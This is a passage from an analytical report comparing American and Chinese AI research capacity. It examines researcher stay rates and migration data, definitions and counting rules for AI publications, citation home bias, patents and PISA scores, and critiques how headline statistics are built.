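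*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the study, adds that returnees are increasingly among the stronger performers in their fields. The pattern may differ in AI because American companies bid harder for these researchers there than in most other fields.

### What doctoral records show

Conference samples include few people and cover only a small part of research. The US government has a much larger source, a survey of people who earned doctorates at American universities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, uses the survey to calculate stay rates for graduates who held temporary visas when they finished. The table shows the percentage of these graduates who were living in the United States on 1 February 2023, from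 NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026).

| Group | About 5 years after graduation (class of 2017–19) | About 10 years after graduation (class of 2012–14) |
|---|---|---|
| All science and engineering | 73% | 68% |
| Computer and mathematical sciences | 75% | 76% |
| Citizens of China | 83% | 85% |
| Citizens of India | 86% | 75% |
| Citizens of Iran | 97% | 96% |
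| Citizens of South Korea | 50% | 45% |

The Chinese stay rates of 83 and 85 percent fall inside the 79 to 92 percent range for Carnegie's group of 100 researchers, so top AI researchers from China seem to stay about as often as other Chinese scientists with American doctorates. NCSES doesn't give a rate for Chinese computer scientists because its table breaks graduates down by field and by citizenship, but not by both.

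Each column describes different people, so a row doesn't follow one group over time. The computing row, for example, doesn't show that a few people came back between their fifth and tenth years. India's figures could mean that Indian graduates often leave in their second five years, or that the class of 2017–19 was keener to stay than the class of 2012–14. Data from a single survey date can't separate these explanations.

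There is some evidence for late departures. Most foreign graduates need a green card to stay permanently, and the law caps how many each country's citizens can receive in a year. Research published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, linked each year of green-card delay to a fall of 2.4 percentage points in the stay rate of Chinese graduates, relative to graduates from the rest of the world. Indian graduates' stay rate was lower only when delays reached five and a half years or more, by about 8.9 points. The same research found that students' stated plans at graduation help to predict whether they stay, but that actual long-term stay rates follow some very different patterns. Surveys of intentions are therefore a poor substitute for finding out where people went.

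The government survey has its own weaknesses. It samples about a tenth of past graduates, includes fewer of those living abroad and gets fewer replies from them. In *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead matched nearly every American science and engineering dissertation from 1980 to 2019 to the graduate's later publications. They used the affiliations on those papers to infer the country where each person worked. About 10 percent of all graduates had left the United States within five years, 20 percent within ten and 25 percent within fifteen. Among those with AI-related dissertations, between 20 and 30 percent had left within fifteen years.

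These numbers look lower than the government's because they include American citizens, who rarely emigrate. Shvadron and colleagues put the five-year emigration rate at about a quarter of the foreign share of graduates, and the fifteen-year rate at about half of it. If everyone who left were foreign, a quarter of foreign graduates would be gone after five years, close to the 27 percent that NCSES found, and half would be gone after fifteen. Shvadron and colleagues find their emigration rates consistent with a 2022 report on long-term stay rates from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which used the government survey.

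Their method works only for people who keep publishing, and their charts include only graduates with at least five papers. An AI researcher who joins a secretive company therefore drops out of the data, whether the company is in San Francisco or Hangzhou. The study also suggests that the United States loses only part of the benefit of a scientist who leaves, and that the new host gains less than the headcount implies. American patents account for about 70 percent of worldwide patent citations to emigrants' earlier work and half of the citations to what they publish abroad, while the destination country's share rises from 2 to 10 percent.

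### When a stock begins to shrink

A high stay rate doesn't guarantee that a stock of researchers will hold up. Take Carnegie's result, with 87 percent left after six years, and assume that the same proportion leaves each year. The yearly stay rate s satisfies s⁶ = 0.87, which gives s = 0.977, so about 2.3 percent leave every year. A stock of 1,000 loses 23 people in the first year, and it shrinks if fewer than 23 arrive. If S₀ is the starting stock and A people arrive at the end of each year, the stock after t years is

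S₀sᵗ + A(1 − sᵗ)/(1 − s).

| Arrivals each year | Stock after six years |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1,210 |
| 23 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 927 |
| 0 | 870 |

Anyone who followed only the original 1,000 people would find 870 of them in every row, and so couldn't tell whether the country's stock had grown by a fifth or fallen by an eighth.

Because the stay rate is uncertain, so is the break-even point. Keeping the stock level would take about 39 arrivals a year at a stay rate of 79 percent, or about 13 at 92 percent. The decline is also slow. With ten arrivals a year, the stock would eventually settle at about 436, but it would take 30 years to get halfway there. A government could cut arrivals by more than half and see little change in the number of researchers over the next one or two elections.

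A country that keeps its number of researchers constant loses share as the field grows. NeurIPS accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, an increase of about 24 percent a year. If the number of researchers grew at that pace, a country that relied on arrivals alone would need about 267 in the first year to keep its share, compared with 23 to keep its number constant.

### The 89 percent headline

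The best-known figure on arrivals comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 survey, which reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year. The institute's summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), repeats the 89 percent figure. Most readers will take it to mean that 11 people now arrive for every 100 who arrived in 2017.

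But the chapter behind the headline measures mobility as net flow, not arrivals. American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. If the 89 percent refers to this series, the 2017 value was about 236. Net flow can fall by a much larger percentage than arrivals. For example, if arrivals had fallen from 600 in 2017 to 300 in 2025, and departures from 364 to 274, net flow would have fallen 89 percent, from 236 to 26, while arrivals fell 50 percent.

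The units are also unclear. The chart describes its values only as a 12-month rolling average, and the methods appendix doesn't state whether they are people per month or per year. But the 2025 figures for all 21 countries are whole numbers divided by twelve, rounded to two decimals. India's −16.92, for example, is −203/12. Only about one in eight two-decimal numbers would fit this pattern by chance. An average of twelve monthly headcounts would produce it, so the American figure is almost certainly 26 people a month, or about 312 a year, down from about 3,900 a year at the peak.

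In 2025 the United States had a net gain of 312 people from abroad, which added 0.14 percent to the 220,520 AI authors and inventors the survey counts there. The peak flow would add about 1.8 percent to the same number.

Late reporting probably exaggerates the recent fall. The data come from Zeki, a company that builds career histories from public profiles and research records. People often update their profiles months after they move, and Stanford HAI explains that Zeki keeps a person's last known residence until a new one appears. A researcher who moved in autumn 2025 may still be listed at the old one. Zeki smooths the series over twelve months to reduce the effect, but averaging can't add moves that haven't been recorded yet. An 80 percent fall to 26 a month implies a net flow of about 130 a month the year before. If the data captured only half of the moves in 2025, the true net flow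 that year would be 52 a month, and the one-year fall would be 60 percent.

The survey's policy chapter fits this explanation. Stanford HAI reports there that both inflows and outflows have declined across regions, and concludes that talent is increasingly staying put. Late updates would produce the same pattern, because they hide both arrivals and departures. But they can't explain the whole decline, because the net flow had already dropped from 324.6 to about 130 before 2025, and people had had longer to update their profiles for those earlier years. The decline is probably real, but its size is doubtful until a later edition revises the 2025 figure.

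The policy chapter also describes India as turning from an exporter of talent into a net importer, but the research chapter gives India the largest net loss of any country in 2025, about 203 people. When fewer people move in either direction, net losses shrink, but that alone can't turn them into gains.

A larger problem is that Zeki covers 21 countries and China isn't one of them. The survey states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, and the summary adds "by far", but Digital Science's count, which included China, put China well ahead of the United States. Zeki's total can show that the United States is ahead of India and Germany, which come next with about 50,000 each.

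China's absence may distort the flows too. The 2025 net flows of all 21 countries add up to a gain of only four people a year. This could be a coincidence, but a total near zero would also result if the data mostly recorded moves among the 21 countries and missed moves to and from everywhere else. In that case, a researcher who moves from Stanford to Tsinghua may not count as a departure, and under the last-known-residence rule might remain in the American stock for years. The most quoted number on American AI migration would then leave out moves between the United States and China, the ones most of its readers have in mind.

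### Visas and enrolments

Official student data are better for tracking arrivals because universities and consulates record them as they happen, though the data cover every subject, not only AI. The American government issued 23 percent fewer new student visas in 2025, with large drops for China and India, among others (Times Higher Education, *New student visas dropped 23 per cent in 2025*, 2026). New foreign enrolments fell 17.7 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Open Doors, the standard annual count of foreign students run by the Institute of International Education (IIE) (Nair, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*, 2026). IIE's quick survey of 809 institutions found a further 15 percent drop in autumn 2026 (The Korea Times, *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%*, 2026). If that survey is representative, the number of new foreign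 students has fallen by about 30 percent in two years.

The total number of foreign students has fallen much less. Open Doors counted 1,146,163 in 2025–26, 2.7 percent fewer than the year before. This includes people on Optional Practical Training (OPT), a scheme that lets foreign graduates work in their field for up to three years, whose number grew by 14 percent. Without them, enrolment fell 8.3 percent, according to 虎嗅网's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the data. People on OPT arrived years earlier, and the growth in their number kept the total from falling further. Their number has now begun to fall too, by 6 percent in the autumn 2026 survey.

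Graduate students matter most for research, and their numbers have dropped further, by 13 percent in 2025–26. The number from China fell 16.8 percent and the number from India fell 34.4 percent. The number of students from all countries in mathematics and computing fell 6.3 percent. These figures combine master's and doctoral students, but doctoral students supply much of the research workforce. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) found that applications and offers for autumn 2026 fell at both levels, but less for doctorates. NCSES reports that foreigners on temporary visas earned more than half of the American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Master's graduates also contribute to AI research. In Zeki's data, 42 percent of AI authors and inventors in the United States have a doctorate and 34 percent have a master's degree.

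NCSES's stay rates can be used to estimate how much a fall in arrivals would reduce the number of graduates who stay. Of the 15,850 Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2017–19, about 13,150 were still in the country in 2023. If a sixth fewer had come and the same 83 percent had stayed, about 11,000 would have remained. With no fall in arrivals, the stay rate would have had to drop from 83 to 69 percent to produce the same loss. Commentators would treat a 14-point drop in the stay rate as an exodus. A one-sixth cut in admissions gets less attention, and it wouldn't show up among doctoral graduates until the early 2030s.

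The American stock is so large partly because the intake mostly grew for decades. NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* shows that the number of doctorates going to Chinese and Indian students on temporary visas rose between 2013 and 2023. Those graduates are now part of the stock, and most of them entered their programmes before the recent restrictions.

Policy could still change both arrivals and stay rates. In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a rule limiting student stays to a fixed period of at most four years, but a federal court blocked it on 14 September, before it took effect. In October the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application and $30,000 for an extension, according to 凤凰网's *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国* (2026). Students usually use OPT to move from a student visa to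 a work visa, and 95 percent of the institutions in IIE's autumn survey thought that students would probably look at other countries without it. The fee would affect people who are finishing their degrees now, but would barely affect the hundred people Carnegie tracked, since nearly all of those who stayed already have permanent jobs.

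## Publications, citations and patents

Following researchers from job to job is slow and leaves gaps, so many comparisons count their papers instead. Stanford HAI put China's share of the world's AI publications in 2024 at 17.8 percent and the American share at 7.3 percent. These figures depend on what the analyst counts as AI, which database and languages they search, and how they divide a paper between countries. Another analyst who made these choices differently put China's share about twice as high.

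### What counts as an AI paper

Stanford HAI counts AI papers using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. It takes the English-language papers that OpenAlex files under computer science and runs a program that matches their titles and abstracts to a list of 15,000 topics to identify the papers on AI. This gave about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, or 41 percent of all the computer science papers in the catalogue. The total includes journal articles, conference papers, books and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), so a NeurIPS paper counts the same as a chapter in a little-known book.

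Digital Science found only about 60,000 AI papers for the same year in its own database, Dimensions, according to Times Higher Education. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) also uses OpenAlex, but through the OECD, which counts a paper only if OpenAlex tags it as AI or machine learning. This leaves out papers on language or images that have neither tag. Other academics count every paper published in a chosen list of respected venues. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 leading conferences and counts 106,622 papers from 2000 to 2024, fewer than half as many as Stanford HAI counts for 2024 alone.

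Hung cites a 2021 comparison of search strategies that found no agreed definition of AI research. There probably can't be one, because the right boundary depends on the question. A government interested in frontier capability would want to count papers from something like the 13 conferences. A government interested in diffusion capacity would also want to count a hospital's paper on reading X-rays with an old image classifier, which Stanford HAI would miss if OpenAlex filed it under medicine.

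How AI is defined affects each country's share of papers because countries specialise in different topics. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorts nearly half a million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. China's share of computer vision papers was larger than its share of all AI papers, while the United States was stronger in language and robotics. A definition that drops many vision papers therefore lowers China's share.

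Counting only English-language papers also understates China's output, since its researchers publish in Chinese-language journals too. Stanford HAI's figures don't show how many such papers exist. Leaving them out probably distorts comparisons of total output more than comparisons of leading research, because researchers everywhere use English to reach an international audience.

### Dividing a paper between countries

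Counting methods differ in how they credit a paper with two authors at one American university and one at a Chinese university. Stanford HAI uses full counting, which gives each country a whole credit. Fractional counting splits a single credit between them. Hung and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that ranks countries by their most cited papers, split it by author, so the United States gets two thirds and China one third. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025), a study of how often countries cite themselves, splits it by address, so each country gets half.

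| Counting rule | United States | China | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fractional, by author | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Fractional, by address | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Full counting measures how many papers a country took part in, and fractional counting estimates how much of the work it did. The choice matters because international collaborations are common. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), a report on a Chinese index of frontier AI research, put them at 29.9 percent of AI papers. Zhou and colleagues found they were nearly half of the papers in their selected venues in 2020.

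The counting rule can also change the ratio between two countries. Suppose 40 papers have only Chinese authors, 20 have only American authors and 10 have equal numbers of both. Full counting gives China 50 and the United States 30, a ratio of 1.67. Fractional counting gives them 45 and 25, a ratio of 1.8. China's lead widens because joint papers are a third of American output in this example but only a fifth of Chinese output. The real pattern seems similar. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) presents Digital Science's finding that China is the strongest AI research collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union, and Times Higher Education adds that China relies less on collaboration than any of them.

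Full counting creates more credits than there are papers, so shares calculated by dividing by the number of papers add up to more than 100 percent. Stanford HAI's shares for the world's regions add up to 100 percent, so it must have divided by the number of credits, and the 17.8 percent is China's share of all credits. The share of papers with at least one author in China is higher, and would be about 21 percent if there were a fifth more credits than papers.

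### Papers without a country

OpenAlex had no usable affiliation for 39.3 percent of the papers in Stanford HAI's 2024 total, so their country is unknown. These papers stay in the total, which lowers every country's share. The table shows the shares China and the United States would have under three assumptions about where the unknown papers came from.

| Assumption about the unknown papers | China | United States |
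|---|---|---|
| None came from this country | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| They had the same mix as the known papers | 29.2% | 12.0% |
| All came from this country | 57.0% | 46.5% |

China's true share could thus lie anywhere from 18 to 57 percent, though the extremes are unlikely. Its lead over the United States is more certain than this range suggests. For the United States to have matched China, its share of the papers of unknown origin would have to exceed China's by 27 points (40 percent to 13 percent, for example). That would be surprising, since China leads by a wide margin among the papers of known origin.

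Papers with no known country made up 20.7 percent of publications in 2023 but received only 7.5 percent of citations, so they drew about a third as many citations each as the average paper. Missing addresses are therefore a bigger problem for counts of total output than for counts of influential work.

Press coverage often gives China's share of AI papers as 23.2 percent, a 2023 figure from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2024 figure is 17.8 percent, but among papers with a known country, China's share was 29.2 percent in both years. Its share of all papers fell because the share with no known country nearly doubled, from 20.7 to 39.3 percent. The American share of all papers also fell, from 9.2 to 7.3 percent, and Stanford HAI's text describes a decline of 3 points. Among papers with a known country, the American share rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.0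 percent.

Other figures changed too much in the same year for the changes to be real. According to the two editions, government institutions produced 7 percent of China's AI papers in 2023 and 25 percent in 2024, while the share from Chinese universities fell from 84 to 55 percent. OpenAlex probably changed how it labels institutions, or lost the labels for many universities, so none of the shares by type of institution can be compared across these two years.

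### How far the databases agree

Stanford HAI counts over four times as many AI papers as Digital Science, but their comparisons between countries are similar. Digital Science found that China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined. In Stanford HAI's data, China has 17.8 percent of AI papers, and the United States and Europe together have 18.3 percent. The two used different databases and different definitions of AI, so errors are unlikely to explain the agreement.

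Hung finds a larger lead for China, with nearly 36 percent of AI publications in 2025, up from under 5 percent in 2000. In his data, the United States and the European Union together had less than 25 percent in 2025. Fractional counting explains part of the larger lead, and the narrower definition may too. The OECD also gives shares only for papers with a known address, about 51 percent of the total, so Hung's 36 percent is more comparable to Stanford HAI's 29 percent than to its 17.8 percent. He counts only mainland China, so his figure is slightly lower than it would be if he included Hong Kong, as some trackers do. He treats 2025 as provisional because databases take months to add new publications.

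China publishes more AI papers than any other country and, by most definitions of an AI paper, two to three times as many as the United States. These counts don't measure the papers' quality.

### The most cited papers

The usual way to judge a paper's quality is to count how often later papers cite it. By Stanford HAI's count, Chinese work received 20.6 percent of AI citations in 2024, European work 19.5 percent and American work 12.6 percent. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives 1.2 for China and 1.7 for the United States. On average, an American paper therefore drew about one and a half times as many citations as a Chinese one. The 2023 figures give almost the same result.

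Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, which for 2024 is about one in every 2,600 AI papers. The United States had 64 of the top 100 in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China rose from 33 to 41. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country, so the counts for the ten places that Stanford HAI charts for 2024 add up to 155.

Hong Kong is one of the ten, with 15 papers. If it counts as part of China, as it did in MacroPolo's tracker, China's total is between 41 papers (if all 15 also have an author in mainland China) and 56 (if none do). The United States has 46, so its lead in the top 100 may depend on how Hong Kong is counted.

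Country counts on a list of 100 papers also vary a lot from year to year. Australia had two papers on the list in 2023 and 14 in 2024, but its research can't have become seven times as good in a year. The list for a given year also changes as citations accumulate, though usually not by much. Stanford HAI credited the United States with 59 papers for 2022 in one edition and 58 in the next.

### ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker

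ASPI avoids the volatility by counting a much larger group of papers, the most cited 10 percent in each of 74 technologies. It compares each paper only with others of similar age, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), an article on the institute's own site, reports that China published the most of these papers in 69 of the 74 technologies between 2021 and 2025, up from 66 between 2020 and 2024. One of the three technologies in which China took the lead was natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, where the United States had held a narrow lead.

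The tracker also rates the risk that the leading country will gain a monopoly. ASPI calls the risk high when that country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as the second-place country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. ASPI now rates the risk high for machine learning, and Capital Brief reported that generative AI and computer vision had received the same rating in an earlier update.

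A high monopoly risk in generative AI is hard to reconcile with a market in which American companies make most of the strongest models. ASPI's answer is that the tracker measures research effort, not a country's present technological level, and that highly cited papers are a leading indicator of what a country will be able to do later. e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a repost of a Nature news story, reports a milder criticism from Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University. He thinks the tracker measures academic momentum well but can't reflect a country's overall ability to innovate.

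"Monopoly" is also an odd word for a lead in published papers, because laboratories anywhere can read them and use their methods. Such a lead could become an advantage that others can't copy if using the methods takes skills that only people who did the research have, but the tracker doesn't measure that. Research leads can also disappear. In the technologies most recently added to the tracker, ASPI found that the United States had an early and often overwhelming lead before China overtook it.

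Changes from one update to the next deserve little weight because the 2020–24 and 2021–25 windows share four years. Replacing 2020 with 2025 can be enough to reverse a narrow lead. Many papers from late 2025 also had few citations at the time of the update, so small differences in citation counts determine which of them reach the top 10 percent.

### Home bias in citations

All of these measures count a citation the same way wherever it comes from. Researchers tend to cite work from their own country, and a country whose researchers do this more than others will look more influential than it is. Qiu and colleagues tried to measure this effect by tracing 202 million citations to the 3.75 million articles that 461 leading English-language journals in 20 scientific fields published between 2000 and 2021.

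Chinese papers received 57.2 percent of their citations from China, and American papers received 37.1 percent of theirs from the United States. Those shares alone don't prove any bias, because a country with many researchers will supply many citations to everyone, including itself. Qiu and colleagues therefore asked what share a country would receive from home if citing papers spread their citations without regard to nationality. The answer is the country's share of the world's papers, so

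home bias = share of citations that come from home − share of the world's papers.

China's home bias was 57.2 − 14.9 = 42.3 points, and that of the United States was 37.1 − 21.2 = 15.9 points. Iran and India came next after China, with 23.2 each. China's home bias had grown from 28.5 points at the start of the period, and it was the largest in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science.

They then reduced each country's home citations to the level the benchmark predicts, which amounts to multiplying all of the country's citations by one minus its home bias. China's 16.9 million citations become 16.9 × 0.577, or about 9.8 million, and America's 81 million become about 68 million. China falls from second place in the world to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

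Whether the adjustment is fair depends on why the home share is so high. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some Chinese researchers cite colleagues and senior figures who may later judge their grants or promotions. As support, they found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to go to papers on the same topic. They also compared citations with trade and found that China sells an unusually small share of its goods and services to itself for a country of its size, so a general tendency to look inward doesn't explain the citations. But they did not try to establish the cause, and at least three other things could raise the home share.

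One is neglect by foreigners. The home share rises if Chinese researchers cite Chinese papers too often, but also if everyone else cites them too rarely. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, found that in chemistry, Chinese articles received half as many American citations as articles from other countries, before any adjustment for quality. Suppose that Chinese researchers cited fairly and foreigners cited Chinese work at half the fair rate. Of every 100 citations that Chinese papers deserved, 15 would come from home and 85 from abroad, but only 42.5 of those 85 would be made. The home share would be 15/57.5, or 26 percent, and the formula would give a home bias of 11 points without any favouritism in China. Neglect on that scale could therefore explain about a quarter of the 42 points. Correcting for it by discounting China's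 own citations would also be unjust.

The 14.9 percent benchmark is also too low because it averages over 22 years, during which China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1 to 25.8 percent. Most citations to Chinese papers date from the later years, when far more of the world's authors were in China. The study's regressions, which compare countries within each field and period, put China's home bias 27 to 32 points above the average country's. That is smaller than the headline figure but still at least seven times the average.

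Specialisation is the third possibility, and the most relevant to AI. If half of the world's specialists in some branch of computer vision work in China, half of the citations in that branch should come from China, even if everyone cites fairly. The 20 fields in the study are too broad to detect such specialisation. Zhou and colleagues' finding that China concentrates on vision suggests that it exists, and Caixin's report also describes Chinese AI research as the most concentrated on popular topics. The subject-matter check is evidence against this explanation, though, since specialists who cite one another should be writing about the same things.

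A larger study has since found similar levels of home citation. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026) summarises work by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, who used 44 million publications from nearly 12,000 journals. Between 58 and 68 percent of citations to Chinese papers came from other Chinese papers, even for breakthrough papers. China published 32 percent of the world's papers in 2022, and subtracting that share gives a home bias of 26 to 36 percentage points. This estimate is rough because many of the cited papers are older, but it is close to the regression estimates.

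Neither study is about AI, where leading journals matter less than conferences. As an experiment, one can apply the 2025 study's discounts to Stanford HAI's AI citation shares. This lowers China's share from 20.6 to 11.9 percent and America's from 12.6 to 10.6 percent, cutting China's lead from eight points to about one. That overcorrects, because China has a larger share of AI papers than of all scientific papers since 2000, so a fair benchmark would have a higher expected share of domestic citations. After a proper adjustment, China would probably still lead in AI citations, but by much less than eight points.

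Home bias also affects ASPI's tracker and the top-100 list. A Chinese paper with 40 citations would have about 23 after the same discount, and some papers now in the top 10 percent would drop out. The cut-off would also fall, because every country has some home bias, but by less than the Chinese totals. Some of ASPI's "three times the nearest competitor" ratios might then fall below three.

### What companies don't publish

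Citation counts leave out unpublished research, and frontier models and highly cited papers now come mostly from different institutions. Companies alone, with no university co-author, produced 17 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2021, 19 in 2022, 7 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. In 2025, companies alone made 87 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI classes as notable, and universities alone made one.

The fall from 17 company-only papers to 6 overstates how far companies have withdrawn, because it leaves out papers they write with universities. Those fell more slowly, from 31 in 2021 to 25 in 2023. Across both kinds, companies contributed to at least 48 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and at least 32 in 2023. In 2024, Google had seven papers in the top 100, tied with Stanford University for the most of any organisation, although only six papers came from companies alone.

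Stanford HAI attributes the decline to competition and writes that many industrial labs publish less often or disclose less when they do. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report was among the most cited AI papers of 2023, yet it withheld the model's size and training method. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code fully open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) or the training time for several of their largest systems.

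Studies of authors also find companies pulling back. Li and colleagues found that collaboration with industry has shrunk in machine learning, the subfield closest to the large models. Jurowetzki and colleagues, cited by Hung, found that deep learning specialists and highly cited researchers were the most likely to leave universities for technology companies. After the move, their papers became less novel and drew fewer citations. The researchers may have become less productive, or they may have kept doing good work that their employers didn't let them publish. Publication data can't distinguish these explanations, which have opposite implications for a country's research capacity.

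Corporate secrecy has little effect on the total number of AI papers. In 2023, companies wrote 16.5 percent of American AI papers and 8 percent of Chinese ones. If companies in both countries halved their output, the United States would lose about 8 percent of its papers and China about 4 percent, which would barely change the ratio between them. The effect is larger among the most cited papers. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of American papers in the top 100 fell by 18, and the number of company-only papers from all countries fell by 11. If all 11 had been American and papers from other countries had replaced them, their loss would account for more than half of the American decline. The real proportion is lower, since some of those companies were Chinese or British and American universities must have filled some of the gaps.

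The top 100 has become a less valid measure of research capacity since 2021, because companies are not publishing a growing share of the work behind the best models. As a result, it understates the capacity of the United States more than that of other countries.

### Patents

Companies that won't publish may still apply for patents, but patent counts have the same problems of definition and home bias. By Stanford HAI's count, China accounted for 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1 percent. American patents, however, received 51.9 percent of the citations that later patents made to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, against 29.8 percent for Chinese ones. That comparison favors the United States because more of its patents are old and have had time to collect citations. The counts also depend on what qualifies as an AI patent. Stanford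 SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Hanming Fang and colleagues, reports that the American patent office's own classifier finds fewer than four in ten true AI patents. With a better classifier, Fang and colleagues counted 183,302 grants in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States, a ratio of nearly four to one, compared with about six to one in Stanford HAI's data for 2024. They also used the rise in a company's share price on the day it received a patent to estimate the patent's value, and found that AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries. This is evidence against the view that subsidies have merely filled China's total with worthless patents. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less, while Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors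 cite American patents more intensively than American inventors cite Chinese ones. The difference may arise because Stanford HAI compares total flows of citations and Fang and colleagues compare the propensity to cite. Until someone reconciles the two findings, patent citations are weak evidence that either country depends on the other.

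## School tests, degrees and student skills

Papers and patents record past research, while education data describe students who may become researchers. That can take many years, since a 15-year-old who took an international test in 2025 could finish a doctorate around 2037.

### Who takes the PISA test

The best-known school data come from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each country randomly samples schools, then 15-year-olds within each school. Statisticians weight the results to represent all 15-year-olds in school. In 2025, according to the OECD, 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies represented about 33 million. The OECD originally set the scale so that its members averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100, so a 100-point gap is still roughly one standard deviation.

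This method works well for whatever population a country enters, but China has never entered the whole country. Shanghai took part alone in 2009 and 2012 and came first in all three subjects. In 2015 Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong joined it, and the Chinese entry fell to sixth in mathematics, tenth in science and 27th in reading, according to *Pisa*, a report in the British education magazine Tes. In 2018 Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, and China returned to the top in mathematics and science. Better teaching is unlikely to explain so large a recovery in three years. Fortune (2019) nonetheless took the 2018 scores as a sign of future economic strength.

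There are no Chinese results for 2022 because pandemic closures kept schools from giving the test. Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang took part again in 2025. More than 12,000 of their students sat the test, according to 欧 (2026), *透视PISA中国成绩单*, an article in the official newspaper China Education Daily. The table shows some of the average scores.

| PISA 2025 | Mathematics | Science | Reading | Computational problem solving |
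|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese provinces | 612 | 597 | 527 | 560 |
| Singapore | 563 | 560 | 535 | 563 |
| Japan | 525 | 538 | 503 | 557 |
| United States | 463 | 502 | 490 | 513 |
| OECD average | 463 | 482 | 461 | 500 |

The four provinces are among China's richest. They have about 14 percent of the mainland's population but, because their populations are older, only about a tenth of its children. The sample also misses some children of migrant workers, because household registration rules push them back to their home provinces for upper secondary school. The national average therefore depends mostly on the other nine tenths of Chinese children, whom PISA doesn't test. If they scored 463 in mathematics, the OECD average, China as a whole would score about 478, only 15 points above the United States.

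The sample can still support a minimum count of China's strong students. In mathematics, 54 percent of students in the four provinces reached the top two PISA levels, compared with 8 percent in the United States. If the four provinces have 1.4 million 15-year-olds, about 760,000 of them are strong students, compared with about 320,000 of 4 million American 15-year-olds. China would therefore have more than twice as many strong students as the United States even if its other provinces had none. The American figure is less certain than most because the United States missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards in 2025.

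The Wall Street Journal used these results to argue that weak schools could hold the United States back in its technology rivalry with China. According to iNews24's *학생 학업성취도 中이 美 압도* (2026), a Korean news report on that article, the newspaper converted the 149-point gap in mathematics into more than seven years of schooling. The conversion assumes that one school year equals about 20 points. That is a reasonable rule of thumb for a small gap, but for a gap this large it implies that the average American 15-year-old does mathematics at the level of an eight-year-old in Shanghai.

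PISA's new test of computational problem solving is probably closer to what AI researchers do. On that test, the gap between the four Chinese provinces and the United States is 47 points, about a third as large. In the four provinces, 16.4 percent of students expect a science-related career, which 欧 describes as low by international standards.

### Averages and the far tail

Very few students in any country become researchers, and those who do come mostly from the top of the distribution. A country's average says little about how many students it has there. If scores follow a normal curve, the number of students above a threshold t is

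N × (1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)),

where N is the number of students, μ their mean, σ their standard deviation, and Φ(z) the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose country A has 14 million students and country B has 4 million, roughly the numbers of 15-year-olds in China and the United States, and A's mean test score is 0.3 standard deviations higher. The table gives the number of students above each threshold, with thresholds measured in B's standard deviations from B's mean.

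| Threshold | Country B | Country A, same spread as B | Country A, spread 10 percent narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91,000 | 624,000 | 412,000 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 48,500 | 18,900 |
| 4 | 127 | 1,510 | 276 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 18 | 1.2 |

Country A has a higher mean score than country B and more than three times as many students. If the two countries' scores are equally spread out, A's lead in the number of students above the threshold grows from about 7 to 1 at two standard deviations to 16 to 1 at five. If A's scores are 10 percent less spread out, its lead shrinks as the threshold rises, and at five standard deviations the two countries are about equal. News reports on PISA almost never mention the spread of scores.

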